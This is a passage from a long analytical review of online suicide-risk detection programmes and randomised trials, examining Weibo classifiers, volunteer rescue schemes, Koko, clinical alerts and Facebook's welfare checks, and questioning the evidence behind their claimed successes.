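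The paper's abstract reports a precision of 86%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 0.86, but its results table gives 85%, 85% and 0.85 for the best classifier. The abstract's figures cannot all be right, because that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.82. The table's figures are consistent with each other.

Even those scores may be too high for the comment section itself. Suicidal comments made up 22% of the training collection but only 10% of the comments posted in April. Between July 2017 and July 2018, the classifier scanned 387,823 comments and flagged 24,727 (6.4%). If a tenth of the comments were still suicidal, it found at most 62% of them, even if every flag was correct. But suicidal comments may have become rarer, since their share had already varied between 9% and 12% from week to week in April.

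The programme messaged all 12,486 people whose comments it flagged. Liu and colleagues describe no human check before the messages went out. *Exploring the Suicide Mechanism Path of High-Suicide-Risk Adolescents*, a later paper from the same project, includes a step in which people re-read the comments the model had flagged.

Each message explained the project, offered encouragement, listed hospitals and helplines, and linked to a questionnaire. It also invited the recipient to write back to a counsellor. The 12 counsellors, who were 23 years old on average, had worked with suicidal people before and received three hours of training for the programme. They helped people define a problem, compare solutions and make a plan, and tried to persuade them to seek professional care.

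### What the respondents said

In all, 5,542 people (44%) responded. Of these, 4,318 completed the questionnaire and 2,321 wrote back to a counsellor; 1,097 did both. Liu and colleagues accepted only 1,403 of the questionnaires as valid and did not explain why they rejected the rest.

Among those 1,403 people, 89.7% reported suicidal ideation in the past two weeks, although the question also covered thoughts of hurting oneself. Half had a plan, usually a vague one, and 39% had attempted suicide before. More than half (51.7%) had sought no help from anyone, and only 12% had gone to a professional. Of the 678 who had sought help, 77% thought it had been no use. The programme reached some people whom other services had not reached or had not helped.

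The 89.7% covers only people who gave valid answers, so it does not establish the system's precision, though Liu and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they cite the answers as evidence that the model works. Of the 12,486 people messaged, 11,083 gave no valid answer, and someone whom the classifier had flagged by mistake had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about suicide. If only half of the people messaged were suicidal, and 20% of them and 2% of the others returned valid questionnaires, about 90% of the answers would still report suicidal thoughts. From the answers alone, the true share of suicidal people among those messaged could be anywhere between 10% and 99%.

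The same problem affects the finding that 69% considered the contact acceptable. People who resented the message probably ignored it, so their views are missing. Liu and colleagues also counted a score of 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, as acceptance. The average score was 4.35, which suggests only mild approval even among those who answered.

Liu and colleagues compare their 44% response rate with earlier research in which 14% of college students with mental health problems had sought professional help. They conclude that outreach prompts more people to seek help than traditional methods do. However, answering a message takes much less effort than seeing a professional, and they did not report how many people went on to see one.

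### Fewer words about death

The researchers had hoped to repeat the depression questionnaire a month later, but too few people had completed the first one. Instead, they counted words in the public posts of 2,031 people who had written back to a counsellor, and compared the month before the contact with the month after. Death-related words fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of all words, or six fewer in every 10,000. Words about the future increased by a statistically significant amount, but so slightly that both figures round to 0.34%.

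People who write less about death may be less suicidal, or they may have become more guarded after learning that strangers were reading their comments. A bigger problem is that the programme contacted people because they had just written something that looked suicidal. People picked out at an unusually bad moment will usually be closer to their normal state a month later, with or without help.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Liu and colleagues warn that it might explain their result. This is a serious possibility because Coppersmith and colleagues found that periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted only hours. A comparison with flagged people who received no message would have shown how much the words changed without contact, so Liu and colleagues recommend a randomised trial.

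### Searching by hand in Oregon

Lines for Life, a suicide prevention charity in Oregon, has run Safe Social Spaces since 2019. *An Intervention Program for Youths Whose Social Media Posts Suggest Increased Suicide Risk* (Levy, Teo and Nielsen, 2024) describes how staff find posts without a classifier, by scrolling through recent ones on Discord, a general chat platform, and on TalkLife and Vent, two apps for talking about mental health. When a post suggests a crisis, staff use it and the writer's earlier posts to judge whether the writer is under 24, and then send a private message about what the person wrote. Lines for Life's slides, *Safe Social Spaces* (2024), also list Reddit, Tumblr and Amino among the platforms staff watch.

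If the person replies, the conversation continues until they and a staff member have made a safety plan, which sets out what the person will do and who they will turn to if the danger returns. If the person does not reply, staff send a list of services. When staff believe someone is in immediate danger, they can contact emergency services or child protection, or ask the platform to send help. They do not track what the platform does next.

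By early 2024 the programme had made more than 3,000 contacts, and 1,834 people (61%) had responded, including those who wrote back only to say that they were fine. Angie Nielsen, who helps to run the programme and is one of the paper's authors, said in a radio interview that about 30% of those contacted went on to have a real conversation (Frost, 2024, *Safe Social Spaces program run by Lines for Life uses social media*).

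The response rate is higher than on Weibo, perhaps because the messages seem more personal. Staff write about the particular post and do not say they work for a crisis programme unless the person asks. Genevieve Castle, one of the staff, said in the same interview that many young people avoid crisis lines because they distrust professionals. Castle uses an alias, with a profile that mentions work at a youth crisis centre. The 61% is therefore the response rate to a sympathetic stranger, and fewer people might answer a message sent openly by an institution.

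### Volunteer rescuers in China

A second programme scans the Weibo comment section that Liu and colleagues used. Its volunteers call it Tree Hole Action, after the Chinese internet term for such places, "tree holes", which comes from a fairy tale about a secret told to a hole in a tree. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme's first two and a half years.

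The project's founder, Huang Zhisheng, wrote the software, which runs day and night. It compares each comment with a structured map of concepts about suicide, time, place and desire, and applies fixed rules to grade the risk from 0 to 10. Level 6 or above means the writer has at least a plan. The software sends these comments to the volunteers' group chat every day, with a link to each account.

This is a much stricter test than the one in Liu's study. In a 16-day sample, the software put 0.8% of comments at level 6 or above, compared with the 6.4% that Liu's classifier flagged. The project's reviewers judged 82% of the warnings in that sample to be correct. Yang and colleagues found that only 6% of high-risk comments showed no definite suicidal thoughts, so one would expect more of the warnings to be correct. The share may be lower because a comment can be suicidal and still have the wrong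 risk level. Neither check counted the dangerous comments that the software missed.

At the end of 2020 the project had 389 volunteers, about a third of them psychiatrists, psychologists or counsellors. The others had varied backgrounds and had to complete more than 20 hours of online training and pass a test. Volunteers write privately to people at levels 6 and 7. At level 8 and above, they also search the person's online traces to find and warn relatives and friends, and they may call the police if the person does not reply.

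After a rescue, each team member fills in a form and grades the result.

| Grade | What the volunteer reports | People, July 2018 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent messages but received no answer | 5,283 |
| 2 | Received an answer, or joined a rescue group | 2,804 |
| 3 | Talked several times and eased the person's suicidal mood | 1,969 |
| 4 | Made personal contact, or warned family, an employer or the police, and temporarily prevented a suicide | 801 |
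| 5 | Won the person's trust and temporarily prevented a suicide, or helped to stop a group suicide | 859 |

The total is 11,716 people, about 55% of them above grade 1. Yang and colleagues combine grades 3, 4 and 5 and report that the project prevented 3,629 potential suicides.

### Counting suicides that did not happen

To count prevented attempts, researchers need to know how many people would have attempted suicide without the contact and how many did so with it:

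attempts prevented = people contacted × (risk without contact − risk with contact)

If 30 of 1,000 people contacted by a programme attempt suicide within a month, compared with 36 of 1,000 similar people who were not contacted, the programme has prevented about six attempts. Nobody could say which six people would otherwise have attempted suicide. Tree Hole Action and Safe Social Spaces instead count a success each time someone who seemed to be in danger later seemed better.

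At Safe Social Spaces, staff judge how serious the danger was at the start of a conversation and how safe the person seemed at the end. Nielsen said in the interview that they enter both scores into a rubric, which a former staff member devised, to get a rough idea of what the conversation might have prevented. In one case, staff recorded an "avoided outcome" after a young person who had a plan and a way to carry it out said after the conversation that they no longer intended to act and felt more hopeful. Staff had recorded 163 avoided outcomes by early 2024, a category that includes self-harm as well as suicide attempts.

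Publicity about the programme soon dropped the distinction between self-harm and suicide attempts. Medical Xpress' *Crisis intervention program leverages social media to reduce suicide risk* (2024), a press release from the university where two of the paper's authors work, opens by saying that the programme may have helped deter more than 150 youth suicide attempts, but later describes the same 163 cases as self-harm that can include suicide attempts. *When Peers are the Help Needed* (2025), by the charity Lines for Life, says the programme may have prevented "significant numbers of suicide attempts".

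The figure of 163 prevented attempts is too high to accept on the staff's judgement alone. About 900 people had a real conversation with staff. The American survey given earlier found one attempt for every six adults with serious suicidal thoughts. At that rate, the 900 would make about 150 attempts over the following year, fewer than the programme would have prevented with one conversation each. The figure could still be right, because young people who post in a crisis are probably at higher risk than the average adult with suicidal thoughts, and self-harm is more common than attempted suicide.

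The Chinese figure is even less plausible, because it implies that 31% of the people the volunteers messaged, including those who never answered, would otherwise have died. Spittal and colleagues put the yearly suicide rate at 2% even among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, a group at very high risk. At that rate, about 234 of the 11,716 people messaged would have died within a year. More than half of the 3,629 cases are grade 3, meaning the volunteer reported only that the person's mood had improved.

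The volunteers' forms record 7,844 people helped between January 2019 and March 2020, but some people may be counted more than once. Up to six volunteers work on a case, each fills in a form, and Yang and colleagues describe no step for removing duplicates. The software identified only 3,236 high-risk users over a slightly longer period. Volunteers may have found some of the others in different ways, but double counting could explain much of the difference.

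Neither programme can follow people for long. Staff in Oregon know only what anonymous users tell them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find out whether the people they contacted later died by suicide. SHINE's *Tree Hollow*, an article from a Shanghai news site, describes a girl whom the volunteers tried to console in March 2018. She seemed to have given up the idea of suicide, but 47 days after they first learned of her suicidal thoughts, she posted a farewell message and died. Under the grading scheme, a volunteer who filled in the form after a hopeful conversation could have recorded her suicide as prevented.

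Castle said that nearly everyone contacted by Safe Social Spaces had already received at least one public reply from another user offering encouragement or a chance to talk. If such a person feels better the next day, the reason may be the staff member's message, the other replies, or that the mood passed on its own.

Yang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the project had "temporarily prevented" 3,629 potential suicides, but left out "temporarily" in their results. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness*, a literature review, also omits the word when it lists the 3,629 among its findings. SHINE later reported more than 6,000 prevented attempts and at least 3,000 lives saved, without explaining how either number was calculated.

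Researchers could at least ask the people who received help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of follow-up calls by an American crisis line, in which 79% of clients said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. Their answers are better evidence than a rescuer's impression, though people cannot be sure what they would have done otherwise, and those who agree to an interview may be the most grateful.

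### How many people a programme can handle

Records of who answered and how much work followed are more reliable, because staff can count messages and hours directly. On Weibo, about 234 people a month wrote to the 12 counsellors, or about 20 per counsellor. Most people (88%) sent ten replies or fewer, but 114 sent more than 50 each. A service that planned for the average conversation would underestimate how much of its counsellors' time a few people take up.

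Finding people by hand is slower. Staff at Safe Social Spaces aim to make at least six new contacts in a shift of four or five hours. At six per shift, 3,000 contacts would take 500 shifts, or about two a week over five years. Nielsen said in 2024 that the charity was considering software that would give staff a ranked list of posts at the start of a shift, so they could deal with the most urgent first.

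Tree Hole Action already has such a list but too few volunteers to act on it. According to SHINE, the software identifies roughly 50 suicidal people on a typical day and up to 200 on some days, while each rescue needs five or six volunteers and can last from three months to several years. The project had grown to more than 900 volunteers but could help only about a tenth of the people it found. Volunteers often leave because the work is so hard. In the early years they wrote to people from level 6, but they now step in only at level 9. Many people with a plan but no date therefore probably get no message, though a standard message like the one in Liu's study would take almost no effort to send.

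There is little newer evidence. Lines for Life (2025) wrote in its annual report that it was expanding Safe Social Spaces, although Congress had cut $1.6 million from YouthLine, the youth crisis service that runs it. In its June 2025 article, the charity mentioned emergency rescues with local first responders, but did not report their number or outcomes.

Spahn and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2025 on easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Only three of the 24 studies they included examined outreach messages, and one was the 2019 Weibo study. In another, by Keasar and colleagues, 69.8% of the responses to the messages were positive, but this figure again excludes everyone who did not respond. Spahn and colleagues call the results promising but inconsistent, and ask for randomised trials where feasible.

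## Randomised trials of what to do after a flag

Researchers have tested several responses to signs of suicide risk, including messages, calls and treatment programmes, by choosing at random who receives them, so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Addressing people's reasons for avoiding crisis services made them somewhat more likely to say they had used one, and a pop-up warning made doctors much more likely to ask about suicide. But in the largest trial, neither of two outreach programmes reduced self-harm, and patients offered one of them harmed themselves more often than patients in usual care. No completed trial seems to have tested whether flagging people automatically and then responding reduces self-harm.

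### What a comparison group adds

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that offered 6,227 American outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts an online course in coping skills. Over the next 18 months, about 96% of them had no recorded self-harm, compared with about 97% of similar patients who received only their usual care.

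The University of Illinois Chicago describes a small trial of single-session crisis interventions for adolescents. At follow-up, about 40% of participants no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week. That figure appears to combine all the groups, including the control group, so it does not show how many would have improved without an intervention.

A trial measures the effect of the difference between what its groups receive. If a social network flags 10,000 users and messages a random half of them, the trial tests the message. If it sends one half a helpline number and the other half an offer to chat, the trial shows which works better, but not whether either is better than doing nothing. To test detection itself, researchers have to switch the software on for some users or clinics and off for others, and count self-harm among everyone, including people the software missed.

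Researchers are understandably reluctant to run a trial in which the control group includes people who seem suicidal and don't get even a phone number. This objection is weaker when a programme cannot contact everyone it finds. The volunteers of Tree Hole Action could help only about a tenth of the people their software identified, so they could have chosen at random among equally urgent cases and still helped just as many people. The objection also depends on contact being helpful, which the trial is meant to test.

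### Why trials hardly ever count deaths

Suicide is so rare that a trial needs an enormous number of participants to detect a change in it. The approximate number needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who have the outcome without the programme, and p₂ is the share with it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

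In Simon's trial, 45 of 18,644 patients (0.24%) died from self-harm within 18 months. A trial would need about 91,000 people in each group to detect a programme's effect if it cut this rate by a quarter, and the comparison would be between roughly 220 deaths and 165. The table shows the formula's results for other outcomes. The last row is based on an assumed rate of 15 suicides a year per 100,000 adults.

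| Outcome | Without the programme | With it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a crisis service | 40% | 50% | 385 |
| Any recorded self-harm in 18 months, high-risk outpatients | 3.1% | 2.3% | 6,900 |
| Death from self-harm in 18 months, the same outpatients | 0.24% | 0.18% | 91,000 |
| Suicide in one year, all adults | 0.015% | 0.011% | 1.5 million |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because many people ignore an offer of help. Suppose a programme halved the risk of death for those who took part, but only 31% of people took part. That is the share who engaged with one of the programmes in Simon's trial. If participants started with the same risk as everyone else, the average risk would fall by only 15.5%, and the trial would need about 250,000 people per group. A large social network has that many users, but it would have to match their accounts to death records.

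Most trials measure something more common than suicide attempts, such as suicidal thoughts or help-seeking, and assume that attempts will fall too, but that doesn't always happen. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk*, published in 2025, tested a therapy app on patients in psychiatric hospitals. The app produced a lasting reduction in suicidal thoughts but had no effect on the time to a first suicide attempt. The researchers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit on attempts, so they had less data than planned. No flag triggered the treatment, but the result is a reason for caution about any system shown only to reduce suicidal thoughts.

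### Getting flagged users to a crisis service

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested a response to an automatic flag on Koko, an anonymous app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. A classifier screened every post for signs of serious, imminent harm, whether from the writer or from an abuser. When its confidence was below 95%, three trained moderators judged the post, usually within two minutes.

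The app randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two versions when they joined. Of the 29,304 who posted, 1,580 (5.4%) had a post flagged by the system. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Those in the control group then went back to using the app.

The app asked the others how likely they were to try the services. The 21.8% who answered "very likely" also went back to the app. The rest saw a menu of common reasons for avoiding such services, each with a short reply. Someone who feared that a helpline would send the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Among the reluctant users who later answered the follow-up questions, 53% said they just wanted to chat, 43% did not want the police called, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense.

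Among those who answered the follow-up about half a day later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had tried one of the services. The treatment group was 23% more likely to report using a service (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%), which amounts to one extra person reporting use for every 11 who received this version. This is a useful effect for a short automated exchange.

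But only 652 of the 1,580 people (41%) answered. Counting everyone else as not having used a service lowered the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%. The true difference could be smaller still. It would almost disappear if, among people who did not answer, 30% of the treatment group and 36% of the control group had used a service. Statistical adjustments for missing answers gave nearly the same result as the main analysis, but they cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

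People also reported the outcome to the same app that had just encouraged them to seek help, so users in the treatment group may have felt more pressure to say yes. It is unclear which part of the exchange worked, since asking people how likely they were to use a service might have prompted some to try it. People who explored more of the reasons were no more likely to try a service. Robert Morris, one of the researchers, co-founded Koko.

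Only 65.5% of flagged users agreed that they were in crisis, although the classifier's precision had been 90% on labelled posts. About 18% said the system had made a mistake, and 17% said they had written about someone else. Of those who said the system had made a mistake and who answered the follow-up, 41% later said they had used a crisis service. Some of them may have hidden a crisis because they feared the consequences, or the reports of service use may be unreliable.

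Koko later tried a similar approach with users of other networks. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) compared a crisis hotline with a single-session exercise meant to support hope and help-seeking. According to a Vice article reproduced on downes.ca, Koko's software detected crisis-related language on partner platforms such as Tumblr and directed the users who posted it to Koko. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with, and those at risk were then randomly assigned to receive either the hotline number or the exercise, which took about a minute.

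This design can show which of the two responses works better for people who follow the link and answer the chatbot. People who ignored the link were not compared, and they may be the hardest to help. The trial also could not show whether flagging helped, because every participant had already been flagged.

Other online trials have been small. *Recruitment of Participants and Delivery of Online Mental Health Resources* describes a 2018 pilot trial in which researchers looked for depressed young people on Tumblr and sent them resources. They had to exclude many profiles because of age, language or privacy restrictions, and recommended asking future participants whether they found the approach intrusive. Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a completed trial on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans. The trial tested educational messages meant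 to encourage users to contact mental health services when distressed, but it planned for only 29 participants, far too few to detect an ordinary effect reliably.

### Offering a programme nobody asked for

Simon and colleagues ran the largest trial and measured a more relevant outcome. They found participants through a routine depression questionnaire at four American health systems. According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, patients were eligible if they had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days in the past two weeks. The flag therefore came from patients' own answers rather than a software prediction.

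According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers assigned patients to groups before offering them anything. They did not contact the usual-care group. They still counted patients who ignored or refused an offer as part of the group that received it. This resembles real outreach, where people who never reply also have to be counted, but it makes the effect of taking part harder to detect.

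The two programmes lasted up to a year and worked mostly through messages in the patients' online health accounts:

- In care management, staff regularly asked patients about suicide risk, told their clinicians the result and encouraged them to attend follow-up appointments.
- In skills training, patients watched videos about mindfulness, paced breathing and two other skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment for people who harm themselves. A coach sent messages encouraging them to practise.

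Fatal or nonfatal self-harm occurred in about 3.3% of patients offered care management, 3.9% of those offered skills training, and 3.1% of those in usual care. The paper's abstract gives 3.27% for both care management and usual care, but the usual care figure is probably a misprint, because that group had ten fewer cases. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), a summary by the research network that supported the trial, reports 3.1%.

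The rate of self-harm was 29% higher with skills training than with usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64), or about eight more people per 1,000. For self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the estimated increase was 34%, but the confidence interval was also compatible with no difference. There is evidence of harm, but it is not overwhelming, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

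Care management made no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.07, interval 0.84 to 1.37). The result is compatible with anything from a 16% reduction to a 37% increase. The earlier cost calculations assumed that safety plans and follow-up phone calls reduce attempts by 17%, which is just outside this range. The trial does not test that assumption directly, because it used online messages rather than phone calls.

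According to The Mental Elf, Simon and colleagues suggested that the videos about breathing and mindfulness led to more self-harm because some patients found the limited help unsatisfying and became more discouraged. Only 39% engaged with skills training at all, and 2% stayed engaged for more than nine months. In both programmes, risk was highest among patients who took part for less than three months and lowest among those who actively declined.

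These comparisons do not show that a brief attempt at the programme caused harm. Patients chose whether to continue, and some may have stopped because their condition was getting worse. Those who declined may have felt better. Contact with a coach may also have made patients more likely to report self-harm that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. But patients in all three groups used other health services about equally, and recorded self-harm did not clearly increase with care management, which also involved regular contact.

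Simon told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that staff need to know how patients are reacting to their messages, and should not keep contacting someone who finds them unhelpful. The Duke Clinical Research Institute says that offering these programmes to people who had not looked for them may not have helped, a concern that applies directly to online flagging.

The comparison is limited, though, because all the patients already had access to specialist mental health care, as the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out. A first message might do more for someone with no care. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers' view that the findings are not an argument against identifying suicide risk in health care. This is fair, because the trial tested only what happened after identification.

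### Showing a doctor the alert

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested how to get clinicians to respond to a computed risk. When a patient checked in at one of three kinds of neurology clinic at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model used their diagnoses, medications, past visits and personal details to estimate their chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. The trial included the 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) where the estimated risk was at least 2%.

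In half of these visits, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician. In the other half, the patient's electronic record showed only a small warning, which the clinician had to notice and open. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those without it. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a trial at one medical centre.

However, of the 121 visits in which clinicians responded to the pop-up by saying they would assess the patient, only 63 had an assessment in the notes. Those 63 were 22% of all visits with the pop-up, compared with 4% for the quieter warning and 8% for similar patients a year earlier. The researchers found assessments in the earlier notes by searching for set phrases, so the comparison with that year is rough. Still, a warning that clinicians can easily overlook seems to have very little effect.

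The trial could not show whether the assessments helped anyone, because the records contained no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric emergencies in either group in the 30 days after the visits. The average estimated risk was about 3.3%, which implies roughly 20 attempts among these patients. Either the model greatly overestimated risk in the neurology clinics or the records missed events. If the records are right, the pop-ups interrupted clinicians for patients at much lower risk than the model estimated.

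Both groups also received some kind of alert, so the trial did not compare the model with ordinary care. A larger trial may do so. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a plan to introduce a suicide risk model in three health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics start using a system one after another, in random order, so researchers can compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. Staff at these health systems may normally stop asking about suicide when a patient skips the questionnaire or denies having such thoughts. The model could identify some of those patients.

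### Support triggered by a phone

A just-in-time intervention delivers help through a phone when someone seems to need it. Trials of these interventions have produced little evidence so far, and in those described here, the help is triggered by a survey answer rather than a change in sleep or movement.

Many of these are micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise the same person. Syfrah lists one that planned to enrol 103 psychiatric patients and survey them up to six times a day in hospital and for four weeks afterwards. Whenever a patient reports elevated suicidal thoughts, the phone is randomised to send or not send a reminder to use a safety plan or another way of coping. Within a couple of hours, the patient receives a short survey about how they are doing.

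If each of the 103 patients reported elevated thoughts ten times, the trial would have about 1,000 moments to compare, enough to detect a short-lived effect with few participants. But a reminder sent on Monday may still help on Tuesday, when the phone sends nothing, which would make the reminders look less useful than they are. The design also cannot show whether a month of reminders prevents an attempt, because every patient receives some.

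DecenTrialz, another trial-listing site, describes a similar study of patients in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which was still recruiting in May 2026. The study randomises patients each time they submit a survey and offers support based on the strength of their urges and intent. Neither trial seems to have published results yet.

Coppersmith, who led the study of how long suicidal thoughts last, has worked with Jaroszewski to adapt Koko's exchange about barriers for use with phone monitoring. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool was developed and tested for usability. A later trial would have to test whether the tool makes patients more likely to call a helpline.

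The nearest published example outside suicide prevention is also small. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, followed 25 people waiting for psychotherapy. Over 18 days, the participants completed 2,689 surveys and received 377 prompts, about 15 each, to contact friends or others who could support them. The study was designed to test whether such a trial was practical, and was too small to settle whether the prompts relieve depression.

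Longer trials assign each patient to one group for the whole study. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* describes SmartCrisis 2.0, a trial that follows patients in Madrid with recent suicidal behaviour for up to 12 months. Both groups answer surveys on their phones, but only one receives a personal safety plan, supportive messages and short exercises through the app. Since everyone is monitored, any difference between the groups should come from the support rather than from being asked about suicide every day. The 2026 paper reports only patients' survey answers, not the effect of the support.

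An American trial of 360 patients after psychiatric hospital stays includes both daily self-monitoring and just-in-time support. According to BiotechHunter's *Multimodality Adaptive Intervention for Post-Inpatient Hospitalization Suicide Risk Reduction*, the planned start is March 2026, and the main data collection is expected to finish in September 2029. A trial of this size could detect a large change in suicidal thoughts but would be very unlikely to detect a change in deaths.

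### The trial that is missing

Chatbots could make the whole sequence easier to study, because the same program can detect risk, respond at once and later ask how the person is. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) followed 650 users of a mental health chatbot that alerted clinicians to possible risk. In 30 days, 172 users triggered an alert, mostly through questionnaire answers rather than what they said in conversation. Clinicians usually tried to contact them within minutes and reached 73, of whom 44 already had mental health support.

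This study shows that clinicians can respond quickly, but it was not a randomised trial, so it does not show that their calls reduced self-harm. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research on how chatbots' responses affect suicidal users in the short and long term.

None of the completed trials shows whether responding to an automatic flag reduces self-harm or suicide attempts. Koko's software flagged people automatically, but the researchers measured reported use of crisis services rather than self-harm. Simon and colleagues measured self-harm, but their patients were identified by their own answers to a questionnaire. At Vanderbilt, an automatic score prompted clinicians to question patients, but the trial was too small to detect a change in attempts.

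A trial of the missing combination would be large but not impossible. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in self-harm would require roughly 13,800 people, if they harmed themselves as often as the patients in Simon's trial. Koko flagged 1,580 people in six weeks, and at that pace it could enrol enough in about a year. Following them up would be much harder. Fewer than half of the people in Koko's study answered a question later the same day, and because Koko collected no names, the researchers could not have looked for the others in hospital records.

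## Alert systems run by social networks and chatbot companies

Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk in 2017, and its parent company, Meta, now also alerts some parents to their teenagers' searches and chats with its AI. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, alerts the parents of teenagers, and adults can choose to have it alert a friend or relative. These systems cover far more people than any of the programmes or trials described so far. Both companies have explained how their systems work but have published very little about how often the alerts are right, how many people in danger the software misses, or whether the people it flags are safer as a result.

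### How Facebook scores a post

Facebook originally relied on users to report friends' posts that worried them. But users never reported many of the posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, and reported others too late, according to the company's account of its engineering work (Facebook, 2018). The engineers first tried a list of words and phrases linked to suicide, but people also use those words to exaggerate, for example when complaining about homework. They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported, using Facebook reviewers' decisions as labels.

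Card (2018) explains in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that Facebook's team had few confirmed suicidal posts and an almost unlimited number of ordinary ones for training its classifier. Early versions sent reviewers too many harmless posts to be useful. The classifier improved when the team chose its harmless examples from posts that users had reported and reviewers had then cleared. Many of these contained the same words about dying as the serious posts, so the classifier had to learn other differences between them.

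These labels record a reviewer's judgment of a post, not whether its writer was suicidal. They come only from posts that somebody reported, so people with few attentive friends are probably underrepresented.

An early version of the software split each post into short runs of words and gave each run a weight, positive if it was more common in suicidal posts and negative if it was more common in harmless ones. In an invented example, a phrase about giving up might add 2.0 and a mention of homework might subtract 1.5, for a total of 0.5. One classifier scored the post and another scored the comments below it. A random forest, which averages the results of many chains of simple rules, combined both scores with the time, the day of the week and where the post had appeared.

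The engineers later added neural networks that treat words with similar meanings alike, even across languages. They trained one of these networks on comments on posts that reviewers had referred for possible emergency help. Friends of people in imminent danger tended to ask where the person was or whether anyone had heard from them, while people commenting on less urgent posts more often offered to talk. In the best classifier, text made up 80% of the weighting, and other information, such as the number of reactions, made up 20%.

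Comments supply some of the context that a classifier lacks when it analyzes one post at a time. But they take time to arrive, and a lonely person may get none. The engineers published no figures on how well the system worked, either overall or for posts without comments.

If a post's score is high enough, a trained reviewer reads it. If the reviewer thinks the writer may be at risk, they can have Facebook show the writer helpline numbers and a suggestion to contact a friend. In serious cases, Facebook may contact the local authorities. The software also ranks the posts and videos that users report, so that reviewers see the most worrying ones first.

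In November 2017, Rosen announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that Facebook was extending the system beyond the United States, though not to the European Union. Reports that the software flagged as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. This doesn't show how much time the flagging saved, because reviewers would probably have acted faster on the clearest emergencies anyway.

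### Thousands of police calls, but no results

Rosen also reported that in the previous month Facebook had worked with first responders on more than 100 welfare checks prompted by automatic detection. By September 2018, according to Card, the total had passed 1,000. Two months later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, cited 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day. These figures exclude checks prompted by a report from another user.

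The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If both were counts of the same thing, up to 2,500 of the 3,500 checks would have taken place in little more than two months. More likely, "over 1,000" was cautious or outdated, or Davis was counting calls to emergency services while Card was counting visits.

Davis presented the increase as a sign that the technology was working well. But the number of calls would also rise if Facebook lowered its threshold or switched the software on in more countries. Judging the system requires knowing how many of the people were in danger, which Facebook would not say. It also did not disclose the software's accuracy or how the visits turned out for the people visited.

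The missing figure, the share of the 3,500 calls that concerned real emergencies, could change the verdict on the whole programme. If it was 80%, Facebook sent help to 2,800 people in danger and sent responders to 700 who were not. If it was 10%, those numbers were 350 and 3,150. In the earlier invented example, police visits did more good than harm only if more than 20% of them were justified. Given the counts Facebook has published, its share could be above or below 20%.

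Davis argued that releasing too many details might let people manipulate the system. That is a much stronger reason to keep the classifier's phrases and weights secret than to withhold the share of welfare checks in which responders found someone at risk, since nobody could use that number to manipulate the system.

### What Meta runs now

Meta still uses this approach on Facebook and Instagram, including live video, according to its current safety page, *Suicide prevention*. Software looks for worrying phrases and comments, reviewers assess what it finds, and in serious cases Meta contacts emergency services. The page credits these welfare checks with saving lives but does not say how many and gives no accuracy figures.

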